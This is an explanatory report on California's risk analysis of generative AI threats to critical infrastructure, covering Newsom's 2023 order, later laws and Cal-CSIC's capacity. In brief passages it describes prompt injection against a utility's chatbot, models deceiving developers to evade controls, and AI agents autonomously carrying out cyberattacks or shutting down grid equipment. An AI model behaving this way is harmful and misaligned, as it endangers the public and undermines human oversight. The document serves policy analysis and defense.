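# California's risk analysis of generative AI threats to critical infrastructure

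## What the Governor's order required, and of which agencies

California's risk analysis of generative AI threats to critical infrastructure is a security assessment that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered on 6 September 2023. Generative AI (GenAI) produces new text, images, code or other content from patterns in its training data. Newsom gave the state's emergency and cybersecurity agencies until March 2024 to analyze how the use of GenAI could endanger California's energy infrastructure, and told them to plan similar work on other essential systems. These instructions are in the second numbered paragraph of the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023), which mostly covers how state departments should buy and use GenAI.

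Little about the result is public. On 29 September 2024, Newsom signed SB 896, which made the infrastructure analysis a standing duty. In his *SB 896 Signing Message* (2024), he wrote that the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "has been working with" companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, to analyze energy risks, and had convened power providers to share threats and security strategies. He did not write that the analysis was complete. In August 2026, neither the analysis nor any recommendations from it appeared on the California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* page, where the state lists its documents under the order. That month, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026) announced a further program that builds on the analysis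 but disclosed no findings from it.

### What counts as critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would gravely harm public health, safety or the economy. The order does not define the term. In practice, state officials use the federal government's list of 16 sectors, as in Cal OES's report to the Legislature, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025). A 2025 bill on human oversight of AI in infrastructure listed the sectors, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) reproduces its definition. The sectors are energy, water and wastewater, communications, dams, nuclear facilities, transportation, information technology, health care, emergency services, finance, food and agriculture, chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defense industry, government buildings and commercial facilities.

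Newsom's deadline for an actual analysis applied only to the energy sector. The order leaves unclear whether the agencies had to include dams and nuclear reactors, which can generate electricity but are separate sectors on the federal list.

### The duties in paragraph 2

The agencies' central duty was to perform a joint risk analysis, by March 2024, of threats to and vulnerabilities of critical energy infrastructure "by the use of GenAI". Newsom told them to include threats that could lead to mass casualties or environmental emergencies.

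The phrase "by the use of GenAI" is loose. It plainly covers an attacker who uses a model to write malicious code against a utility, and the order's preamble lists cyberattacks among the malicious uses that call for guardrails. It can also cover a utility that hands part of its operations to a model, which then behaves in ways nobody intended. Newsom's subjects for the public recommendations, testing for unintended behavior and human control, suggest that he wanted this kind of failure examined too, since human control over a utility's own systems does little to stop an outside attack.

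The agencies also had to develop a strategy for assessing similar threats to other critical infrastructure. The March 2024 deadline opens the sentence that contains both tasks, so on a natural reading it applies to the strategy as well. Paragraph 2 did not require anyone to carry out those further assessments. A year later, Newsom directed Cal OES to do so for water and communications. The agencies had to consult experts from civil society, academia and industry "as appropriate", but this requirement is in the clause about the strategy, so the order did not strictly require outside consultation on the energy analysis.

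The agencies then had to give the Governor a classified briefing. The order set no date for it beyond "once this analysis is completed", so an unfinished analysis would never have triggered it. Paragraph 2 requires an analysis and a briefing, but not a written report. By contrast, paragraph 1, on the state's own use of GenAI, told a different group of agencies to "draft a report to the Governor". On the day of signing, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* listed the energy work under the label "Risk-Analysis Report". Anyone looking for a document with that title may be looking for something the agencies never had to write.

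Newsom's order required the agencies to publish recommendations, "where appropriate" and without revealing classified information, for further action by the administration or for work with the Legislature. The recommendations "shall address" how to make sure that systems are regularly tested and monitored, so that unintended behavior can be found and avoided, and how to keep systems under "effective human control". The phrase "where appropriate" leaves open whether the public gets any recommendations at all.

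Finally, the analysis and recommendations "should" keep pace with changes in the technology, its applications and risk management practice, whereas the rest of the same paragraph of the order uses "shall". The order sets no maximum interval between updates, and Cal OES decides how often to make them.

So the agencies had latitude over outside experts, publication and updates, and much less over the analysis, the strategy and the briefing. Even the firm duties bind only within the executive branch. Under a disclaimer near its end, the order creates no rights or benefits "enforceable at law or in equity" against the state, its agencies or its employees. A resident, a utility or an advocacy group therefore cannot sue over a missed deadline under the order alone. The Governor is best placed to insist on the work and is the only person the agencies had to brief. Lawmakers appear in paragraph 2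 only as possible partners in acting on the recommendations. SB 896, now in the State of California's *Government Code section 11549.65*, later entitled them to an annual high-level summary.

### Who had to do the work

Newsom gave the job to two centers inside Cal OES, the department that handles disaster preparedness and response for the state.

The Legislature wrote the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), the state's hub for cyber threats, into law in 2018. Under the State of California's *Government Code section 8586.5*, Cal OES leads the center, and the center's main mission is to make damaging cyber incidents rarer and less severe. Its tasks include assessing risks to critical infrastructure. The State of California's *Budget Change Proposal*, the center's funding request for 2023–24, already included that task when it went to the Legislature in January 2023, before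 the order. The energy analysis added a new subject to this existing work.

California opened the State Threat Assessment Center (STAC), its intelligence center for security threats, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to fix failures in information sharing. STAC works with regional centers in Sacramento, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Orange County and San Diego. It has three teams, according to Cal OES's *State Threat Assessment Center* page. One shares information on unfolding events, another studies trends in homeland security, and the Critical Infrastructure team coordinates state efforts to identify, prioritize and protect infrastructure.

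Newsom's pairing of the two makes sense because Cal-CSIC's analysts follow hackers and software flaws, while STAC's infrastructure team knows which facilities matter. The two already overlapped, since STAC is by law a member of Cal-CSIC, and Cal OES described Cal-CSIC using the STAC team's existing infrastructure assessments to learn about critical facilities.

The order then describes the centers as "inclusive of" three departments: the California Department of Technology (CDT), the Military Department and the Highway Patrol. Cal-CSIC's structure suggests that CDT's role was more modest than co-author of the analysis, though on a quick reading the sentence can seem to name five agencies of equal standing.

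By statute the center has a long list of members, among them the Attorney General's office, the state's public universities, an association of utilities, the FBI and the Coast Guard. Only four departments, though, filed the joint budget request. Cal OES calls them the "core four": itself, CDT, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol. NASCIO's *California Cybersecurity 4 Core Partnership*, from the national association of state chief information officers, has the same four. The budget request also shows what each had for the center in 2022–23:

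| Department | Authorized positions | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | 12 | $8,084,000 |
| Military Department | 8 | $1,232,000 |
| Highway Patrol | 4 | $925,000 |
| CDT | 0 | $1,268,000, the equivalent of six positions |

Apart from Cal OES, the departments that make up Cal-CSIC are the three named in Newsom's order. Cal OES used the order's phrase in 2025 when it told the Legislature that Cal-CSIC is "inclusive of" those three. Most likely, whoever drafted paragraph 2 of the order was repeating the usual description of Cal-CSIC and did not choose CDT for its knowledge of AI.

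The Highway Patrol and the Military Department take part in both Cal-CSIC and STAC. A 2009 agreement put the Highway Patrol in day-to-day command of STAC, and the California National Guard, which belongs to the Military Department, joined STAC's governance board in 2013. CDT takes part in Cal-CSIC through its Office of Information Security, but Cal OES does not list CDT among STAC's partners.

Later texts fit this reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 896* (2024) records that in July 2024 a draft of the bill assigned the joint energy analysis to Cal OES, Cal-CSIC and STAC, but not CDT. The enacted law gives the infrastructure analysis to Cal OES alone. Newsom also credited the energy work to Cal OES and did not mention CDT in connection with it. These sources do not show how much CDT's staff contributed in practice. CDT could have had a larger part under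 the order, which has "these agencies" brief the Governor and could mean all five. But the order's text does not support treating CDT as the department responsible for the analysis.

### Two documents that are not the energy analysis

CDT did help lead other work under the order, and two of the resulting documents have titles that make them easy to mistake for the energy analysis.

The State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023), released that November, is the better known of the two. It responds to paragraph 1 of the order, in which Newsom gave CDT, the Government Operations Agency, the Office of Data and Innovation and the Governor's business office 60 days to examine how the state itself might use GenAI. About half of the report covers benefits, such as translating public documents or summarizing comments on state policy. The other half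 causes the confusion because it is titled "GenAI Risk Analysis" and groups risks under headings that include safety, security and privacy.

Some of those risks matter as much to a power company as to a state office. The report's security pages cover prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that push a model into unwanted actions), the poisoning of training data, and more convincing scam messages. But the report doesn't analyze the power grid. It mentions energy infrastructure only to point to separate work, a "classified joint risk analysis" that it says the order requires. That description slightly overstates the order, which applies the word "classified" to the briefing and to information the agencies must not divulge, not to the analysis as a whole.

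In the Government Code, SB 896 places CDT's duty to update "the report" directly before Cal OES's duty to analyze threats to infrastructure. Newsom also combined the two duties when he wrote that the law requires CDT and Cal OES to "update specified reports". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection specified in 2025 that "the report" is the one on benefits and risks. If CDT publishes a new edition of that report, it will not be evidence either way about the infrastructure analysis.

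The other document, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), is form SIMM 5305-F in the Statewide Information Management Manual. The department first issued the form in January 2024, two months before the energy analysis was due, and it lists Executive Order N-12-23 among the documents it aligns with. State entities must complete it for every GenAI system they buy, renew or build, and for free tools that handle state data. The entity's chief information officer describes the product and its safeguards, and rates the risk as low, moderate or high based on the use, the type of data and the damage a security breach could do. A moderate or high rating requires a second part of the form.

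The form's examples of sensitive uses include data that inform water treatment ratios and the load-bearing specifications of bridges. However, each form covers only the risks of one state entity using one tool. It does not cover a hostile group using its own model, or a private utility's software. Even a complete set of forms from every department would not answer the question in paragraph 2.

Completed forms are routine paperwork for buying and running software, and they go to CDT. Their confidentiality may add to the mix-up, because a reader who learns that the state holds confidential GenAI risk assessments under the Governor's order could reasonably mistake them for the energy analysis.

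## How the analysis is carried out: methods, sources and staff

California has not published the method behind its infrastructure analysis or disclosed which risks the analysts considered, how they ranked them or what evidence they used. Federal guidance gives an idea of what a complete analysis would contain, and a report on Cal-CSIC's spending describes some of the state's work in passing.

### What a complete analysis would cover

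In December 2023, three months after Newsom's order, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a preliminary list of the ways AI can endanger infrastructure. Its categories are attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The list appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress.

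In an attack using AI, someone uses a model to plan, automate or scale up a cyberattack or physical attack, for example by writing messages that trick a utility's employees into revealing how to get into its systems. An attack targeting AI systems is possible only where an operator already relies on AI. For example, if control-room staff use a chatbot to look up procedures, an attacker could hide instructions in a document the chatbot reads, causing it to give the staff bad advice. A failure in design or implementation involves no attacker. A poorly planned or tested system malfunctions or does something its operator never intended.

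The evidence analysts need depends on the category of risk. To assess attacks using AI, they need to know what current models can do and who is trying to misuse them. AI developers and intelligence agencies hold most of that information. For the other two categories, analysts need to know which AI systems utilities run and what those systems are connected to. Utilities and their vendors hold most of that information.

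CISA's list covers all AI, while Newsom's order covers only GenAI. Federal guidance is also still changing. NIST, the federal standards institute, took comments until January 2026 on a preliminary draft about securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defense and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined separate NIST guidance on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. That guidance would extend to operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as substations, pumps and valves.

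GAO's review is the best available yardstick because it tested real assessments. An executive order of October 2023 had given federal agencies 90 days to assess AI risks in the infrastructure sectors they oversee. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for a subsector. GAO drew six necessary activities from federal guidance and checked how far each assessment carried them out:

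| Activity | Result for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify how the sector uses or could use AI | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

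The main weakness was that only one assessment included the probability that a given threat could exploit a given vulnerability. The level of risk combines that probability with the harm that would follow, so without it the agencies could not rank their risks. Analysts might know, for instance, that a corrupted control system could black out a city, but not whether to address it before a smaller, more probable failure. GAO found that this gap also helped explain why so few agencies matched protective measures to risks. The measures were often sensible, and included testing AI systems before use, fail-safe backups and a way to shut down a compromised system. These are close to the testing and human control that Newsom wanted California's recommendations to address.

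The federal agencies blamed the short deadline and the lack of data on a fast-changing technology. GAO added that the federal template had not asked for likelihood. California's agencies had about six months, roughly twice as long, and the template came out well before their deadline. If they used it, they may have copied its main flaw. The Department of Homeland Security improved the template in August 2024, but the new version still did not fully cover likelihood. According to the web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the recommendation to fix this was still open in February 2026, and the department then expected to finish by 31 March 2027.

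### The work that Cal-CSIC has described

The fullest public account of California's own work is the report on Cal-CSIC that Cal OES sent to the Legislature. The report is dated 1 February 2025, but its cover letter is dated 7 August. It covers July 2023 to June 2024, which includes the whole period from the order to the March 2024 deadline. Lawmakers had requested the report to check how Cal-CSIC was using new money, so Cal OES organized it around ten gaps in the center's abilities. GenAI comes up only briefly, in passages on an advisory committee, advice from companies and future workload. Cal OES did not mention Newsom's order or say whether the energy analysis was finished.

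The advisory committee belongs to the California Cybersecurity Task Force, which Governor Jerry Brown set up in 2013 and Cal-CSIC now runs. Its members come from government, industry, universities and law enforcement. Cal OES reported that the task force had revived its Critical Infrastructure Subcommittee, with a focus on "risk analysis for generative artificial intelligence (GenAI)" and outreach to particular sectors. This is the closest match in the report to the task in the order. The agencies may have consulted outside experts through the subcommittee, though Cal OES did not name its members or describe anything it produced. The task force as a whole had grown from 450 to more than 1,400 members, but membership is voluntary and members choose how much to take part, so the total does not show how many worked on GenAI.

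Cal-CSIC also asked private companies to assess GenAI both as a "cyber threat enabler" and as a component of security tools. The report describes no comparable work on the AI systems that utilities run, either as targets or as sources of failure. The agencies may have examined these elsewhere, but the public evidence is stronger for only one of CISA's three categories, attacks using AI.

By spring 2026, the task force had a separate Emerging Technology Subcommittee for AI and other new technologies, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The Critical Infrastructure Subcommittee's listed duties included operational technology, supply chains and aging systems, but not AI, so the GenAI work may have moved from that group to the Emerging Technology Subcommittee.

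Utilities were another possible source of information. Cal-CSIC took part in a monthly meeting with energy utilities, facilitated by the California Public Utilities Commission. Cal OES described these meetings as part of its general work with infrastructure sectors and did not mention GenAI in connection with them. The analysts could have used the meetings to ask which AI tools the utilities were using, but it is unknown whether anyone did. Cal OES listed building relationships with the water and wastewater sector as work still to be done.

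Cal-CSIC was also building an inventory of important computer systems in the state, which it calls the "California cyber terrain". It used facility assessments from STAC and software that finds systems exposed to the internet. The inventory was incomplete because some of the data were old and many organizations faced legal or technical obstacles to sharing information. An outside scan would rarely show that a utility had connected a language model to its maintenance records, so the analysts would probably need the utility's cooperation to find out.

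### The test laboratory

Staff can study attacks more directly in Cal-CSIC's operational technology laboratory, which reproduces parts of an electricity network, including the networks of a substation and a control center. They can practice detecting and responding to attacks there without endangering real customers. In principle, they could also test whether GenAI helps an attacker get from an office computer to the equipment that opens and closes circuits, but Cal OES did not report any such experiment.

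The laboratory was only partly operational in the period the report covers. Its older equipment was donated by a single energy utility, and staff had to run some servers as software because the hardware was out of date. Old equipment has some value because power companies keep control systems in service for many years. But one company's equipment cannot represent the variety used across California, and results from it would be hard to apply to a utility with newer controls. Cal OES wanted to add more energy equipment and then expand into water and communications.

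Cal-CSIC could also explore severe attacks through exercises. In June 2024, more than 200 people took part in Cyber Dawn, which simulated a catastrophic cyberattack on California, similar to the mass-casualty threats Newsom had asked the agencies to consider. However, the exercise took place three months after the energy analysis was due, and Cal OES's description of it does not mention AI.

### Staff and workload

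Cal-CSIC's 2023–24 budget request included 26 positions, and by the time of the report it had filled all but two. It had paused hiring in the summer of 2024 while the state settled its budget. The positions cover nine areas of work, including intelligence analysis, incident response and forensics. None of the nine is AI, although the center's strategic intelligence team monitored AI trends. The overview in the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists 1,914 proposed positions for all of Cal OES, without a separate figure for Cal-CSIC.

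Cal-CSIC's threat intelligence branch issued 111 advisories in the year the report covers, and demand for its intelligence work grew to 30 "events/products". The team met every request, but often by working beyond normal hours. Cal OES estimated that the team would have to increase its output by 200 percent just to meet existing requirements for analysis of GenAI threats.

Cal OES did not say which baseline its estimated 200 percent increase applies to. An increase of that size would triple the total, from 111 to 333 if it applies to advisories, or from 30 to 90 if it applies to the events and products. The estimate directly follows a sentence about the 111 advisories, which favors the larger figure. But a risk analysis of the power grid would presumably be a longer piece of work than an advisory, so the smaller figure is plausible too. Cal OES also did not explain how it arrived at 200 percent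 or how many more people the work would take.

The estimate is for future work, so Cal OES evidently thought that much of the GenAI analysis was still to come. The energy analysis may already have been finished, because the remaining work could have involved updating it or analyzing other sectors.

### New sources of information since 2024

In 2024 the companies that build frontier models helped the state voluntarily. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, made some of their disclosures compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as of that September, shortly before it became law. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer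 must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES quotes the final statute as requiring these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. The summaries could be valuable because a company may use a powerful model internally for some time before releasing it, and outsiders would otherwise know little about it.

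SB 53 leaves large gaps for an infrastructure analysis. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition probably excludes the most familiar form of attack using AI, in which a hacker directs a model step by step, for example against a substation. It could cover an AI agent that shut down part of the grid on its own, if the harm were great enough.

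Most incidents also become reportable only after someone has been hurt or serious damage has occurred. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a model found a dangerous flaw in power-grid software during a routine test, its developer would usually have no incident to report. Analysts might learn of such an ability from the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments that the law also requires large developers to publish when they release a new model.

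Developers and members of the public submit their reports through a portal on Cal-CSIC's web page, so the information reaches the agency responsible for the infrastructure analysis, though it may not reach the analysts. Cal OES must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists no requirement to use them in the infrastructure analysis. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the Governor and Legislature an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

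AB 979 covers a different source of information, the companies that sell AI services to the state. It requires Cal-CSIC to write a California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a set of procedures for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. In August 2025 the bill's deadline for the playbook was 1 July 2026, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 979* (2025). The Senate then postponed it to 1 January 2027 (California Legislature, *AB 979*, 2025). The later date is in the law, which took its final form on 3 October 2025, according to AGORA's *California AB 979* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

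It is unclear whether the playbook exists yet. In early November 2026, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page had links for advisories, bulletins, requests for help and incident reports, but not for a playbook. This is only weak evidence that the playbook doesn't exist, because the page is short and the deadline was still two months away. The statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires Cal-CSIC to develop the playbook but does not expressly require publication.

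When Cal-CSIC writes California's playbook, it must consult the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a voluntary federal model released in January 2025 (CISA, 2025). California's playbook must include mandatory procedures for state contractors and vendors to report threats and vulnerabilities they know of in the AI services they sell to the state. Other organizations, such as private utilities, may share information voluntarily. Mandatory reporting could still help protect the grid indirectly, because a vendor may sell the same product to a state department and a power company. Information about threats and defenses shared under California's playbook will be confidential.

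Cal OES told the California Senate Committee on Appropriations that the AB 979 playbook would cost about $713,000 in the first year and $463,000 a year after that until it was complete. The costs included two temporary staff with technical knowledge of AI, which suggests that Cal-CSIC did not have enough such people to spare in 2025, a year and a half after the energy analysis was due.

### The AI Cyber Defense Program

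On 10 August 2026, Newsom directed state agencies to create an AI Cyber Defense Program inside Cal-CSIC. Its staff are to use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents. The Governor's Office also announced that every state agency would appoint an AI Cybersecurity Officer, and that local governments and infrastructure operators would get more access to advanced defenses. Ten days earlier, Newsom had released Cal-Secure 2.0, an updated plan for protecting state government from online threats, including AI-enabled attacks (California Governor's Office, *California launches next phase of state cybersecurity plan*, 2026).

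The program's main purpose is defense, but it could also improve the risk analysis. If Cal-CSIC uses AI to search utilities' networks for weaknesses, it will learn how easily an attacker with similar tools could find them. That would be better evidence than a general survey of what GenAI might do. The announcement did not include a budget, staff numbers or a deadline for having the program running, and it did not commit Cal-CSIC to using the results in its risk analysis.

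Federal funding for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns state and local governments of cyber threats, ended in late 2025, and Cal OES now pays for the membership of public bodies in California. In return, members must assess their own cybersecurity every year with a Cal-CSIC questionnaire. Through this arrangement, Cal-CSIC will get yearly information about the defenses of city-owned water and power systems that join, but not those of private utilities.

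### Why an analysis from 2024 needs updating

AI has quickly become more capable of cyberattacks since the March 2024 deadline. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reported that an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned in June 2026 that models capable of major cyberattacks that could overwhelm government and business defenses were only months away. By August, the California Governor's Office had cited disclosures by leading developers that their systems had independently carried out sophisticated cyber operations in controlled tests. The office did not identify the developers or describe the tests, and success in a test does not prove that a system could disable a working power plant.

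Cal-CSIC's 2023–24 report treats GenAI as something that enables cyber threats, which suggests a human attacker using AI as a tool. That assumption is weaker if a system can carry out most of an operation on its own. People with little training can then attempt attacks that once required experts, and one group can target many utilities at the same time. Attackers already target small utilities in large numbers. The Governor's Office cited a suspected Iran-linked operation against more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota, though it did not claim that the attackers had used AI.

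A blackout caused by an AI agent would do no more harm than the same blackout caused by a person. The biggest change is in how likely an attack is to be attempted, and perhaps to succeed. Nearly all the federal assessments of January 2024 left out likelihood. If California's analysts followed the federal template of the time, they may have no earlier estimate of likelihood to revise when they update their work.

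## The extension to water and communications after the SB 1047 veto

On 29 September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The same day, he signed SB 896 and told Cal OES to extend its risk analysis from energy to water and then to communications. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) presented the wider analysis as one of several measures California would take without SB 1047. Another was to have outside experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, help the state develop guardrails for GenAI.

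### SB 1047 and the argument over the veto

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would at first have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, and to some expensive modified versions of them. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer would have had to secure such a model against misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write and follow a safety protocol that included testing. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

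SB 1047 counted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The model could either carry out the attack itself or give a human hacker "precise instructions" for it. The bill made an exception for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Another clause covered equally severe harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. That might have included disabling a power plant without being asked to. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. It did not list sectors, but the definition would plainly include power, water and communications.

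In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any rules to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

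Newsom cited the infrastructure work as an example of how the state was gathering that evidence. Under his 2023 order, he wrote, "agencies within my Administration are performing risk analyses" of threats to critical infrastructure. He used the present tense six months after the energy analysis was due and named no sector, so it is unclear whether that analysis was late or the agencies had finished it and were updating it.

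Newsom's point about where a model is used has some merit for infrastructure. A small model that controls chemical doses at a water plant could hurt many people, and SB 1047 would not have covered it. The point is weaker for attacks using AI, because the attacker chooses where to use the model. A developer can best prevent that harm before release, when it can test what the model can do. Size and cost are crude measures of ability, but they are available before anyone has misused the model.

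Wiener called the veto a setback for people who believe AI developers need oversight, Courthouse News reported. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied to the veto message line by line and argued that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The bill would also have let the state attorney general hold developers liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

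A state risk analysis cannot replace the duties that SB 1047 would have imposed. Cal OES can identify a danger and recommend a remedy, but SB 896 gives it no power to make a developer test a model or a utility change its controls, and does not require companies to give it information. The state could have had both the analysis and the duties. Under SB 1047, developers would have reported safety incidents to the attorney general, who could also have obtained their full safety protocols and audit reports. Newsom wanted this kind of evidence. His position is strongest if the analyses are done promptly and lead to better rules than SB 1047's. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety information, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes.

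### What Newsom told Cal OES to do

The California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 896 (Dodd, Bill), Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* reproduces Newsom's signing message in full. Newsom described Cal OES's work with frontier model companies and power providers, then directed the agency to "undertake the same risk assessment" for the water sector "in the coming year" and for communications "shortly thereafter". The Office of the Governor of California gave the same instruction in nearly the same words.

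Like the signing message, the press release does not say that the energy analysis was finished. It describes the work with the model companies in the present tense, and only the meeting with power providers is clearly in the past. It also refers to "the work to date", which suggests that the analysis was unfinished but does not prove it.

The new instructions are less strict about timing than the order, which set a March 2024 deadline. "In the coming year" most naturally means by the end of September 2025, but it could mean by the end of 2025. "Undertake" could also mean that Cal OES only had to start the assessment by then. The communications assessment has no date. Newsom did not explain what "the same risk assessment" involves, and the state has not published the method it used for energy.

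Newsom gave these instructions in his signing message. SB 896 does not name either sector, so the instructions depend on his authority over Cal OES. The next governor, who takes office in January 2027, could drop the communications assessment or change its timing without amending the law.

### How SB 896 changed before it became law

SB 896, by Senator Bill Dodd, originally followed the order much more closely. The table compares the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered on 2 July 2024 with section 11549.65 of the Government Code, as enacted by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024).

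| | Text of 2 July 2024 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who performs the analysis | Cal OES, Cal-CSIC and STAC | Cal OES |
| What it covers | Energy | All critical infrastructure |
| When | Perform and "periodically update" | "As appropriate" |
| Severe threats it must include | Mass casualties and environmental emergencies | Mass casualties |
| Strategy for other sectors | Required, with outside experts | None |
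| Who receives the full analysis | Governor and Legislature | Governor |
| What else the Legislature receives | Nothing further | Annual high-level summary |

The change in who does the work probably matters least, because Cal-CSIC and STAC are both part of Cal OES, which can still assign it to them. The wider coverage matters more because it gave Newsom's instructions on water and communications a basis in statute and made a separate strategy for other sectors less necessary. But unlike SB 1047, the law does not define critical infrastructure, so Cal OES has to decide which systems count.

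The phrase "as appropriate" is harder to interpret. It could let Cal OES decide whether to perform an analysis at all, or only when to do one and in how much detail. The second reading fits the rest of the section better, because Cal OES must send lawmakers a summary every year, which it cannot do without an analysis. Still, the law does not require a new analysis each year or a summary that covers every sector.

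The enacted law also omits the order's clause on public recommendations. Cal OES must include recommendations in the analysis "if appropriate", but the analysis goes to the Governor. SB 896 did not repeal the order, so that clause still applies to the energy analysis, but SB 896 does not require Cal OES to publish anything for water and communications. Unlike the order, the law does not mention testing for unintended behavior or human control.

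Lawmakers made these changes in stages. Until July, the bill called for "public recommendations". The privacy committee's amendments replaced these with recommendations inside the risk analysis, which the Legislature would still have received in full. The version of 3 July also required a new analysis every two years. The Assembly made most of the other changes on 19 August, when it removed the two centers, the two-year cycle, the strategy and the Legislature's right to the full analysis, and extended the work beyond energy. The Governor would receive the whole risk analysis and the Legislature only a summary, according to a floor analysis written before the Assembly vote. The Assembly passed the bill on 26 August and the Senate two days later, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB896 Compare Versions* (2024). The Assembly vote was 76 to 0, and the bill had no registered opposition.

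The legislative documents do not give a reason for the August changes to the infrastructure analysis, but the bill's cost is the best clue. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024), a list of bills with significant costs that the committee decides on together, included SB 896 for the 15 August hearing. An analysis for the committee's 7 August hearing had put the bill's potential cost to state agencies at tens of millions of dollars a year or more, mostly for duties unrelated to infrastructure, while the state faced a large structural deficit. Four days after the suspense hearing, the new text dropped many of those duties, including an inventory of high-risk GenAI uses and staff training.

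Cutting costs would explain why the two-year cycle and the strategy disappeared, but not why lawmakers extended the analysis from one sector to all of them, which adds work. Giving the Legislature a summary instead of the full analysis also saves almost no money. Secrecy is a more plausible reason for that change, since a detailed account of weaknesses in the power grid would help an attacker, but this is a guess.

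The estimated cost of the analysis to Cal OES was "unknown but potentially significant" both before and after the amendments, and SB 896 included no money for the work.

### Why water is hard to assess

Three months before Newsom assigned the water assessment, lawmakers received Cal OES's *Cal-CSIC Outreach Plan to Food and Agriculture, Water and Wastewater* (2024). A 2022 law had required Cal-CSIC to plan how it would help these sectors improve their cybersecurity. The plan is about cybersecurity in general, but most of the obstacles it describes would also affect an analysis of GenAI.

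California has about 8,205 public water systems, including schools, churches and rest stops with their own supplies. Only about 2,856 serve residents all year. The state also has more than 900 wastewater treatment plants. Cal-CSIC judged that the largest systems carry the most risk, because they are more exposed and an attack on them would do more damage. But small and medium-sized systems tend to be more vulnerable because they have less money and fewer staff for security. Control over cybersecurity is also far more fragmented than in other infrastructure sectors, so Cal OES cannot learn about most of the sector by talking to a few companies.

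Cal-CSIC also wrote that analyzing the water and food sectors was "beyond the understanding" of both itself and STAC without help from specialists. STAC's method for ranking facilities by importance and vulnerability was for physical infrastructure, so Cal-CSIC would have to adapt it to cyberattacks.

Cal-CSIC expected the outreach to take four years. It had completed the first year, which was for initial research. It would spend the next two deciding which organizations to prioritize, and tailored help for them would begin only in the fourth. On this schedule, Cal-CSIC would still have been choosing its priorities in September 2025, when Newsom's "coming year" ended. For both sectors together, it estimated needing $810,000 a year for three staff and another $2 million for consultants.

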